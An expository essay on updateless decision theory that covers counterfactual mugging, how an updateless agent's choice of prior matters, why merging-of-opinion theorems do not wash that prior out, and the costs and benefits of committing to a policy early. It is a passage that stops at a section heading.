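# Which prior an updateless agent should commit to, and how early

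## What does an updateless agent use its prior for?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In the usual account, the agent has a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Such an agent is called an updating agent because it conditions on what it learns, which means that it drops the possibilities the evidence rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, and uses the new probabilities to judge its next options.

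An updateless agent judges its options by its prior, not by the probabilities it would get by updating on evidence. It finds the plan that looks best by that prior and does whatever the plan prescribes for the situation it is in. A poor prior often does an updating agent little harm, because evidence tends to correct it. But an updateless agent uses the same prior for every choice, so it matters a good deal which prior it has.

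### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, the usual name in this literature for a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega then explains the arrangement and asks for the money. The agent had never heard of the game before this and will never meet Omega again.

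Before the toss there are two branches, that is, two ways things could go. An agent that would pay loses $100 in one and gains $10,000 in the other, and each has a probability of one half:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent that would refuse gets nothing in either branch, so being an agent that pays is worth $4,950. After tails, an updating agent gives heads a probability of zero, which leaves only the tails term of the sum. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent refuses. An updateless agent still uses the first sum, so it pays.

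The updating agent would have wanted to pay if someone had described the game to it a day earlier. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. An updating agent that cares only about expected money would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract, yet without one it refuses to pay Omega. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives it as a main reason for wanting a different theory. In Nesov's story, the agent can't sign the contract in time because it learns of the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract, because it works out what it would have signed and acts accordingly.

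One of Nesov's first readers objected that the coin had already landed and there would be no second round, so paying the $100 would gain the agent nothing. A defender of paying replied with the opposite case, in which Omega says that the coin fell heads and that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the agent were someone who would have paid on tails. Anyone in that position would wish they were someone who pays, and the two cases were equally likely. This is a good reply if the agent still cares about the branch it is not in, but the objector denies that it does. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory), Julian Stastny (2023) concedes that the updateless choice is, to a first approximation, bad by the agent's current lights, and asks what could motivate an agent that isn't already updateless to make it. Whatever the answer, anyone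 who wants to be an updateless agent, or to build one, has to supply the probabilities.

### Choosing a policy

What an updateless agent evaluates is a policy, a rule that says what it will do for each thing it might observe. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(w) · u(w, π)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and u(w, π) is the utility the agent gets in w if π is its policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest V and then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a more elaborate version of the same calculation, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible history of the world given each policy. The agent can do all of it before any observation arrives. Afterwards it only has to look up the answer.

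Importantly, u depends on the whole policy. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent for anything, but it receives $10,000 under one policy and nothing under the other.

Let p be the prior probability of heads, B the prize and C the price. Paying has the value p·B − (1−p)·C and refusing has the value zero, so the agent should pay when

p·B > (1−p)·C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C/(B+C). With Nesov's stakes the threshold is 100/10,100, about 0.0099. An agent whose prior gave heads one chance in a hundred would still pay, with an expected gain of exactly one dollar. The lopsided stakes rather hide how much depends on p. If the prize were $150, the threshold would be 0.4, and a modest disagreement about the coin would settle the matter. An updating agent that has seen tails has p = 0 and refuses at any stakes.

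Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor either. If it predicts each policy correctly with probability q, paying is the better policy when p·(2q−1)·B is greater than (1−p)·C. For a fair coin, this means any q above 0.505.

An updateless agent has to choose its policy as a whole, which it did not do in the earliest version of the theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Suppose the agent chooses each press separately and its prior gives probability r to the other press being red. Red is then worth 5r and green 10(1−r), so the agent presses red whenever r is above two thirds, and may do so both times. An agent that compares complete policies finds that pressing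 green twice is best.

### What ordinary decision theories do instead

The idea of choosing this way goes back a little further than Nesov's post. A commenter there pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that Joshua Von Korff had come up with much the same case. The decision theory itself comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2009. Dai did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", according to the web page *Timeline of decision theory*. Among academic philosophers, Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examined cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejected others' argument that such disasters don't count against a decision rule, and developed a rule on which the agent follows the plan that ranks highest given its initial beliefs.

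The two best-known decision theories, evidential and causal, both describe agents that update. An evidential agent evaluates an act by what it should expect on learning that it performs the act, while a causal agent considers only what the act would bring about (Soares and Fallenstein 2014, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*). This difference doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging, where both agents refuse to pay.

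The formulas in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) show why. Write D for the decision, d for a particular act, and Obs for what the agent has observed. The evidential agent maximises the expected utility E[U | D = d, Obs], and the causal agent maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where "do" marks an intervention from outside. Both expressions condition on Obs, so once the agent has observed tails, the heads branch drops out of the calculation. To make either theory updateless, one replaces the act with a policy and deletes Obs. The first change isn't enough here, because an agent that compares whole policies while still conditioning on tails values every policy of paying at −$100.

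MacDermott and colleagues also work through a case in which the updateless agent usually gets the money. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 in it. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. An updating agent takes both boxes when it sees the million, so it seldom sees the million, and its expected winnings are $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million can expect $990,010. This case for updatelessness is easier to accept than counterfactual mugging, in which an updateless agent that has seen tails only loses money.

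### An updateless agent still reacts to what it sees

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Its policy assigns an act to every possible observation, and can include "take an umbrella if it is raining". One reader of Nesov's post took "updateless" to mean that the agent ignores evidence and must fix a course of action now and for good, but another commenter pointed out that the theory allows an agent to act differently in different circumstances.

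In one example from Dai's post, an updateless agent behaves just like an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored on its accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two.

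The two agents agree because what the agent says after one sequence of draws does not affect its score after another. V(π) is then a sum of separate terms, one for each possible observation, and choosing the best act for each term gives the same result as conditioning on that observation. In counterfactual mugging, V(π) cannot be split this way, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. This is called cross-branch dependence, and without it an updateless agent and an updating agent with the same prior have no reason to act differently.

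### Where the prior comes from

An early objection to Nesov's argument shows how much the decision to pay depends on the prior. A commenter imagined No-mega, as trustworthy as Omega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega's request. Suppose the prior gives probability n to meeting No-mega and 1−n to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1−n) × $4,950 and refusing is worth n × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if n is below about 0.33. This remains true even after the agent meets Omega, because it still counts the branch where it meets No-mega. Defenders of paying replied that nothing in the story makes No-mega at all likely, and that a third being who rewards payers is about as probable and would cancel it out. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about what a sensible prior contains, which the formula for V(π) cannot establish.

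The question hardly comes up in the original story, because the reader is given the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, discusses where the 0.5s in the calculation come from, and the immediate answer is that Omega said the coin was fair. Abram Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that readers also tacitly construct a prior in which the coin could land either way, even though the agent in the story faces a coin that has already landed tails. Demski thinks this step deserves study in its own right. A coin does land one way or the other, and "fair" describes somebody's ignorance. The most accurate prior would give tails a probability of one, and an agent that used it would keep its $100. So accuracy alone cannot make a prior the right one for an updateless agent.

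A real agent isn't told the probabilities, as it would be in a thought experiment. In the realistic case Demski describes, the agent has existed for some time and has come to believe, on good evidence, that it faces Omega and a fair coin. But an updateless agent does not update its prior on that evidence. It will pay only if its original prior already treats the situation in the right way and contains no stronger consideration against paying, such as No-mega. The agent may not even have conceived of the relevant possibilities when it fixed its prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin raise this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* for any agent with limited powers of thought.

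The theory requires a prior P but doesn't specify how to choose it. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Dai described working out what our priors should contain as part of the overall project of philosophy, and doubted that the matter is purely subjective. Another researcher had taken the opposite view in a comment on Dai's earlier post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, arguing that each prior does well in the universes it favours and none does best in all of them. Dai had already said that such an answer would be unsatisfying.

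An updateless agent's standpoint is the particular prior, fixed at some stage of knowledge, from which it evaluates policies. The candidates differ mostly in how much the agent has learned or worked out by that stage. They are listed below roughly from least to most informed.

- A prior ignorant of mathematics, which leaves open even such things as a distant digit of pi.
- A universal prior, which weights every computable hypothesis by the length of the shortest programs that produce it.
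- An ur-prior, meaning the degrees of belief an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all.
- The agent's first beliefs, whatever these happened to be.
- The beliefs of the agent's maker at the time of making it, a standpoint that Dai tried out in a comment in 2009.
- The agent's beliefs after a little learning or thought, as in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), where a program that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements runs briefly before the agent picks a policy.

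The agent's current beliefs, which include everything it has observed, come after the last item on the list. An agent that adopts them as its standpoint has already updated on the coin landing tails, so it refuses to pay Omega, as any updating agent would.

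## Why does evidence not wash out an updateless agent's prior?

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by conditioning, have a standard answer to the complaint that a prior is arbitrary. Two people who start from different priors but keep seeing the same evidence will usually end up with much the same beliefs, so the choice of prior eventually hardly matters. This is called washout. The answer is less useful for an updateless agent. It can calculate the same updated probabilities as anyone else, and these will converge with other agents', but it doesn't use them to choose its policy.

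### The merging theorems

Leonard Savage gave an early version of the result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In it, an agent gives positive probability to each hypothesis on a finite list, then makes a long series of independent observations whose chances differ from one hypothesis to the next. Before it starts, the agent can be almost certain that it will end up nearly sure of the true hypothesis. Another agent with different positive probabilities for the same list can be just as confident, so the two should end up agreeing.

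David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open course in quantitative economics, sets it out with a proof. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over endless sequences of observations. After both agents have seen the first n observations, their disagreement is

dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

where A ranges over all events, including those about the whole infinite future, and "sup" picks out the largest gap. The theorem has one condition, which is that P gives positive probability to everything to which Q gives positive probability. Then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability one according to Q. If the condition also holds the other way round, both agents are certain beforehand that they will come to agree.

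Without the condition, evidence may not bring two agents' beliefs any closer. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that it does so 75 per cent of the time, no run of tosses changes either estimate, and dₙ stays at one for ever. The same problem can arise when neither agent is certain of the bias. If one spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases and the other only over biases below one half, their beliefs merge when the true bias is below one half, but when it is above, the second agent can't follow the evidence and dₙ grows towards one.

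Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved similar results for agents that assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language rich enough to state arithmetic and general hypotheses about the world. The agents learn, one at a time, the truth of simple sentences that together distinguish any two possible worlds. With probability one, the agent's probability for any hypothesis then goes to one if the hypothesis is true and to zero if it is false. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Two priors that are dogmatic about the same sentences merge uniformly, meaning that their largest disagreement over any sentence in the language goes to zero.

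### Doubts about speed and scope

None of these theorems gives the time convergence takes, and Gaifman and Snir point out that it can't be estimated without further assumptions. QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch a coin with a 65 per cent chance of heads. At the start, a sceptic expects heads about 11 per cent of the time and an optimist about 89 per cent. The gap dₙ falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many tosses. But dₙ is a strict measure, because it is the largest disagreement about the entire future. By toss 600 the sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 63.5 per cent and the optimist at 64.7, which is close enough for most purposes.

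Another objection is that the guarantee depends on the prior itself, because "with probability one" means with probability one according to the agents. Gaifman and Snir accept this and call their theorem an "inner justification", which does not justify any particular prior. John Earman raised the objection in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), one of several works that Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) cites for it. The theorems show that agents expect their opinions to converge to the truth, which is weaker than showing that they will.

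Belot thinks the situation is worse than that, because a Bayesian has to be certain of success at some tasks where failure is typical. An agent with almost any open-minded prior can easily learn the bias of a coin. But suppose the agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. If no finite amount of data would settle the question permanently for the agent, someone can construct a string that defeats it. They show digits until the agent thinks the string is probably periodic, then digits that make it think the opposite, and so on without end. Belot proves that the typical string, in a topological sense of "typical", has this effect on such an agent. Yet every prior gives a total probability of zero to the strings on which it would fail, so the agent is certain that it will succeed.

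The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* records two opposite worries about merging theorems, that they are too weak to rescue subjective priors and that they are too strong to be believed. Some replies to Belot relax the rules of probability so that an agent may doubt its own convergence, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) questions whether the resulting beliefs are modest. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, add that the beliefs of two ideally rational agents may move further apart even if they share an infinite stream of evidence.

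These limits mostly concern unusual priors and hard questions. Agents with fairly open priors tend to agree eventually if they share plenty of simple evidence. An updateless agent's difficulty remains even when the theorems fully apply.

### Where the prior cancels

Let o stand for everything the agent has observed by the time it acts. Suppose first that what the agent gets in each world depends only on the act it performs there. The sum V(π) runs over possible worlds, and one can sort the worlds by what the agent observes in them:

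V(π) = Σ P(o) · E[u | o, π(o)]

The sum now runs over observations. E[u | o, a] is the expected utility of act a, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after updating on o. Each act π(o) appears in exactly one term, so the agent can maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately. Within a term, P(o) multiplies the value of every available act by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their ranking, even if the prior gave o only one chance in a million. The agent therefore picks the act with the highest E[u | o, a], as an updating agent would.

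In problems of this kind, washout protects updating and updateless agents equally from a poor prior. If two agents' updated probabilities differ by at most dₙ after n observations, and the best and worst outcomes are M units of utility apart, then the expected utilities they assign to any act differ by at most dₙ × M. Once dₙ is small, they rank two acts differently only if the acts are nearly tied.

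### Where it stays

Now suppose that there is cross-branch dependence, and that what the agent does on observing o also affects its payoff in a branch where it would have observed o′. Hold the rest of the policy fixed. The part of V(π) that depends on the act a is

P(o) · E[u | o, a] + P(o′) · E[u | o′, a]

where the second expectation is the agent's expected utility in the o′ branch, given that it would do a on observing o. Dividing by P(o) doesn't change which act is best, and gives

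E[u | o, a] + (P(o′)/P(o)) · E[u | o′, a]

Evidence still washes out differences between priors in the first term, but not in the ratio P(o′)/P(o). The ratio compares the probability of what the agent saw with that of something it did not see. The merging theorems don't cover this comparison, because they concern what two agents believe after seeing the same thing. An updating agent at o gives o′ a probability of zero, so it doesn't need the ratio. For an updateless agent, the ratio stays the same however long the agent lives and whatever it learns in its own branch. The expectation for o′ has a similar problem, because it depends on the probabilities the prior assigns within a branch the agent can't observe, including the probability that Omega would really have paid.

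Counterfactual mugging shows the effect with a single observation. Suppose two updateless agents, Ada and Ben, face the usual stakes of $100 and $10,000. They agree about Omega and the rules, but Ada's prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Ben's gives it 0.005. Both priors give positive probability to the same outcomes, so the condition of the theorems holds. After both see the coin land tails, they give tails a probability of one and agree about everything, but Ada pays the $100 and Ben refuses.

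| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Expected gain on heads from paying | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | 0.005 × $10,000 = $50 |
| Expected cost on tails from paying | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.995 × $100 = $99.50 |
| Choice after seeing tails | pays | refuses |

The ratio of the prior probability of heads to that of tails is 1 for Ada and 1/199 for Ben. Paying is worthwhile only if this ratio is above 1/100, so only Ada should pay. No experiment they could run together after the toss would make them act alike, because they have no present disagreement for it to settle.

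Evidence that arrives before the branches split, however, can change the best policy, because it belongs to both o and o′. Imagine an agent that also gives heads 0.005, but only because it is 99 per cent sure that the coin has tails on both sides. If it inspects the coin before the toss and finds an ordinary one, the relevant branches are an ordinary coin landing heads and an ordinary coin landing tails. The agent's prior gives each branch 0.005, so their ratio is one, and the best policy is to pay if the inspection finds an ordinary coin. Ben's 0.005 concerns the toss itself, rather than a doubt about the coin that an inspection could remove.

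The same thing happens after a long history. In QuantEcon's simulated run, 386 of the 600 tosses were heads. As the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts merge, the ratio between the probabilities their priors gave to this exact run settles at a constant instead of approaching 1. By toss 600, the optimist's prior had given the run about 59 times the probability that the sceptic's had, and this ratio approaches 76 if the share of heads stays at 65 per cent.

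The mirror image of the run has every head changed to a tail and every tail to a head. The two priors are also mirror images of each other, so the sceptic's prior makes the mirrored run about 59 times as probable as the actual one, and the optimist's makes it about 1/59 as probable. Suppose Omega now asks each of them for $100, and would have paid $1,000 after the mirrored run to anyone who would pay after the actual one. Each weights the $1,000 by the probability of the mirrored run relative to the actual one. The sceptic therefore values it at about $59,000 and pays, while the optimist values it at about $17 and refuses, even though their probabilities for the next toss differ by little more than one percentage point.

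### The same coin every week

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* has a case that tests whether an updateless agent eventually stops caring about a branch that never came about. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the agent pays $100 as usual. A week later Omega makes the same request, explaining that it is still using last week's toss and will return every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week, provided that the agent would have paid in the corresponding week after tails.

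The agent's policy now has to settle in which weeks it pays. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it has already lost, and that the agent discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite. If δ is the weekly discount factor, a number below one, then a policy of paying in a given set of weeks has the value

V = Σ δᵗ × (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) = Σ δᵗ × $4,950

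where the sum runs over the weeks t in which the agent pays. Every week added to the set makes the sum larger. A policy of paying for a year and then stopping is better than never paying and worse than always paying. So the classic updateless agent pays for ever.

By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing. If Omega had tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always paid could expect to be about $495,000 ahead by then, and it could see from its own records that paying was a good idea. With a single toss, an agent in the tails branch can only ever record losses. All of the expected gain is in the heads branch, which the agent has known since the first day is not real.

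Demski suspects that many readers will be happy to pay for the first few weeks but feel foolish by the hundredth, and invites anyone who doesn't feel this way to replace the coin with a binary digit of pi. This feeling is hard to turn into an argument without changing the theory, because the agent learns nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth. Refusing from the start and never stopping are both consistent positions. Stopping halfway would make sense for someone who was running out of money, but the assumption about the value of a dollar rules that out. Demski explores ways to let the agent stop eventually, but they all depart from the classic theory or restrict the agent's prior.

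Paying for ever looks less strange if one is confident that 0.5 was the right prior probability. Demski's other example, which works much like No-mega, undermines that confidence. An agent on Earth has a prior that gave equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth for the sake of the reward in Lizard World, and it will still weight the two worlds equally after a lifetime of seeing no lizards. The example is artificial, but agents need broad priors to learn what sort of world they live in, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. In a universal prior, the weights of these worlds even depend on the choice of programming language.

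Demski imagines a critic who argues that an updateless agent departs from the best play within its own branch only for a good reason, which is a larger gain elsewhere. Demski grants this for an agent that can trust its prior, but answers that a "prior reason" differs from a "good reason".

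## What does committing early cost if a policy can respond to later evidence?

An agent that doubts its prior may want to learn more before it commits to a policy. But a policy assigns an act to every possible observation, so an early policy can prescribe whatever the agent would have done after waiting. Judged by the agent's early prior, the best early policy is therefore at least as good as any plan to wait.

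### The argument from contingent policies

Suppose the agent plans to wait for an observation o and then choose an act by some rule R. The rule might be to update on o and maximise expected utility, or even to adopt a new prior and start again. Either way, the agent ends up doing some act R(o) after each observation. The list of these acts is itself a policy, which we can call π_R, and the agent could have chosen it at the start. So

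max V(π) ≥ V(π_R)

because the largest value in a set can't be smaller than the value of one of its members.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow defend a closely related principle, Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. Someone who must bet on heads or tails has two options. If they can also make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, they have four. Two of these are to bet the same way whatever the weather, so their best option is at least as good as before. They don't have to learn the answer themselves, because they could program a computer to place the bet according to, for example, what the coin is made of.

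Conditionality is easy to confuse with a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before it chooses. Good's theorem needs stronger assumptions than conditionality does, including that making the observation doesn't affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption because Omega's payment depends on whether seeing tails would change the agent's choice.

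Ahmed and Salow also describe a case without a predictor in which looking first does harm. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can be in any of sixty positions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. The person can bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the person gives "even" a probability of two thirds and buys the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position. Deciding beforehand to make neither bet would save the person 60 cents. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence works like this, but if it does, committing early is better than waiting in this case.

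### A coin that may be loaded

Inspecting the coin before the toss can change the best policy in counterfactual mugging, as with the coin that might have had tails on both sides. To compare committing before the inspection with committing after it, suppose in a similar case that the agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the coin being fair and 0.1 to it being loaded. The loaded coin has only a 0.001 chance of landing heads. The inspection happens before the branches split and reveals whether the coin is fair or loaded.

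If the coin is loaded, a policy of paying earns 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 on average and costs 0.999 × $100 = $99.90. The agent should refuse, since paying loses an average of $89.90. If the coin is fair, paying is worth the usual $4,950.

| Plan | Expected value by the early prior |
|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the inspection finds | $0 |
| Pay whatever the inspection finds | $4,446.01 |
| Commit now to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is loaded | $4,455 |
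| Wait for the inspection, then commit before the toss | $4,455 |
| Wait until after the toss, then choose as an updating agent | $0 |

The agent that commits before the inspection does exactly as well as the one that commits after it. Committing early is a disadvantage in many economic models because they assume that a rule can't depend on later information, but an updateless agent's policy can.

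However, the table uses the early prior to value every plan. It also relies on the assumptions that the agent can find the best policy, that its prior covers everything that might happen, and that Omega cares only about what the agent would do. Any of these assumptions could be false in practice.

### Doubts about the prior itself

The inspection changes the best policy because, under the prior, its result is evidence about the toss. Suppose instead that the inspection finds an ordinary coin and the prior gives heads a probability of 0.5. Much later, after thinking about how one should set priors, the agent concludes that it should have given heads 0.001.

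The early policy can have an entry for this situation, but the agent has to fill it in using the early prior. If the agent's future reflections are irrelevant to how the coin lands under that prior, heads still has a probability of 0.5 when the agent comes to this conclusion. Paying then looks worth $4,950, so the entry is "pay", but paying is worth −$89.90 by the standard the agent now accepts. An agent that comes to think it gave Demski's Lizard World far too much weight is in the same position.

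A different early prior might treat later reflection as a good guide to the coin. The entry would then be "refuse", and the agent would in effect defer to its later self. Allowing this is a merit of contingent policies, but how far the agent defers still depends on the early prior, and a prior that is wrong about coins or lizards may well be wrong about how reliable later reflection is. Macé and colleagues point out that a young agent may derive its prior from principles it would reject on reflection, and they find it plausible that such an agent should be able to revisit its commitments when it discovers better ones.

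*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs, and that choosing policies from an early standpoint is likely to amplify the mistakes. In the strongest version of updateless decision theory, that standpoint comes before the agent exists, when it knows nothing about the universe except perhaps what pure reason can supply. If the standpoint also includes the agent's early mathematical beliefs, the agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

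Early commitment has no downside only by the agent's earlier standard, which the agent no longer accepts. A defender can consistently reply that the later standard is just another opinion and doesn't override the earlier one, but this won't reassure anyone who is deciding how to build an agent and isn't sure of the prior.

### Too many policies to compare

Even an agent that trusts its prior may be unable to find the best policy. Suppose it will learn the answers to n yes-or-no questions and then choose between two acts. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and a policy picks an act for each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies. Three questions give 256 policies, and five give more than four billion. With 20 questions, the number of policies has 315,653 digits.

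Without cross-branch dependence, these numbers don't cause a problem, because the agent can wait for the answers and compare two acts. When there is cross-branch dependence, the agent may have to compare whole policies. In the worst case, Omega rewards only one policy, and an agent that can only test policies one at a time has to search through them to find it. Most problems are easier than that. In the loaded-coin case, for example, the agent can consider each inspection result separately, because what it would do with a loaded coin doesn't affect what Omega pays when the coin is fair.

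Leonard Savage used the proverb "look before you leap" for settling a complete plan in advance, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposite approach. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, recounts his admission that nobody can really follow the first proverb, even in a chess game or when arranging a picnic.

Savage meant his theory only for what he called small worlds. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that in these worlds the agent can examine the implications of every possible piece of information beforehand. Savage expected an agent to start with snap judgements about what it would believe in each case and adjust them until they were consistent. Binmore accepts that an agent that had really done all this would be irrational to change its mind later. In a large world, though, an agent with limited computing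 power will think hardest about the events it considers likely, so it would be foolish not to think again if a less likely one happens.

Binmore's point about ordinary Bayesian agents also applies to updateless ones. The inequality above concerns the best possible policy, but a limited agent commits to the best policy it has found. That policy may be worse than waiting, even by the agent's own prior, because waiting lets the agent think properly about the one situation that arises.

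An updateless agent can wait until it has observed something and then work out what its early prior would have recommended, so it doesn't have to write out its whole policy at the start. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests that the real reason for making commitments retroactively is that an agent can't think through every possible commitment at birth. Waiting saves a great deal of work, although the agent must still consider what it would do in other branches that matter. The later calculation may also reveal mathematical facts that the agent didn't know when it fixed its prior, and the agent needs to know whether it may use them.

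### Possibilities the agent never thought of

More computing power wouldn't help with a possibility that is missing from the prior. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and foresees how she will respond. The predictor dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare whatever it does. Alice gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash.

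Alice has only thought of predictors like this one, so her best policy is always to dare, and she expects to get 0. It hasn't occurred to her that the predictor might be crazy and dare no matter what. If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is c, always daring is worth −10c, while swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1. So she should choose the second policy if c is above one tenth.

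Alice's policy has an entry for seeing the predictor dare. The entry is "dare", which is right in the worlds her prior includes but leads to a crash in the one she left out. In other cases the policy may have no entry, because the agent could not have described the observation in advance. Alice could have set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but she would not have known what each policy was worth in that case.

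Macé and colleagues think Alice should revise her prior when she becomes aware of the crazy predictor and then follow the policy she should have chosen at the outset. This may or may not be the right remedy, but the argument from contingent policies gives her no reason to reject it, because that argument compares policies only across the worlds she had thought of.

### Rewards for how the agent chose

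The formula for V(π) also assumes that two agents with the same policy get the same payoff in the same world. Other agents could make this false. Suppose somebody pays $1,000 to anyone who inspected the coin before choosing a policy. The two agents in the table above, one that commits before the inspection and one that commits after it, would do the same thing in every situation, but only the second would get the $1,000. If the payment went to those who chose before the inspection, the first would get it instead.

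An agent that has thought of such people can include them in its prior. But it then has to choose both a policy and a time to commit, and it can't determine the time from the fact that an early policy can copy a later one.

Macé and colleagues give a less artificial example. Other agents may find it easier to simulate an agent that never reconsiders its plan, which would make its commitments more effective. They also show how a predictor could exploit Alice's willingness to revise her prior. An ordinary predictor that would otherwise have swerved can dare in order to make her think of the crazy one. If she then gives the crazy predictor a probability above one tenth, she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. This gives her a reason to refuse to reconsider, and rivalry between agents can push them to commit even earlier.

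### Soto and Yudkowsky on learning

Martín Soto and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and writer on AI, discussed these issues in February 2024. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argued that agents face a fundamental trade-off. Learning helps an agent deal with the world, but an agent whose acts depend on what it learns may lose the strategic advantages of updatelessness.

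Yudkowsky objected in a comment that updatelessness has nothing to do with refusing to learn or being terrified of information. For an updateless agent, learning is just reacting to new information as its past self would want it to in that branch. It should never have to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing something, and Yudkowsky thought the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

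Soto agreed that an updateless agent can make its acts depend on later information, and conceded that calling such agents "scared" of information was perhaps an unfair caricature. Soto sees the problem as deciding which information an act should depend on. More dependence helps the agent respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others. The agent has to decide in advance, before it knows much of the relevant information, and no rule determines the right choice independently of the agent's beliefs.

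Suppose, for example, that Alice has thought of both predictors and has to decide whether her move in the game should depend on what the predictor does. If she gives the crazy predictor a probability of 0.05, she should always dare, because that is worth −0.5 and being ready to swerve is worth −1. At 0.2, always daring is worth −2, so she should be ready to swerve. She can't put off the decision until she has seen the predictor move, because an ordinary predictor would foresee this and dare. Learning everything first and then deciding which parts to use doesn't help either. Soto points out that this decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could still exploit it.

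Yudkowsky is right about what an updateless agent can do. The reply restates the argument from contingent policies and shows that such an agent need not avoid or ignore evidence. It doesn't show that what the past self wanted was sensible. Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants the highest expected value by its prior. But if the prior also determines which evidence the agent responds to and how, the agent can't rely on its ability to respond to evidence to make up for a bad prior.

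Soto also suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, because they would get stuck with early mistakes and fail to coordinate with one another. Whether this is true depends on what those environments are like, which the exchange doesn't settle. In a later comment, Soto grants that allowing for such mistakes in the prior would help, but adds that a prior has to end somewhere, and expects it to end long before the agent knows enough to commit forever.

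## Should the prior be a universal or simplicity prior?

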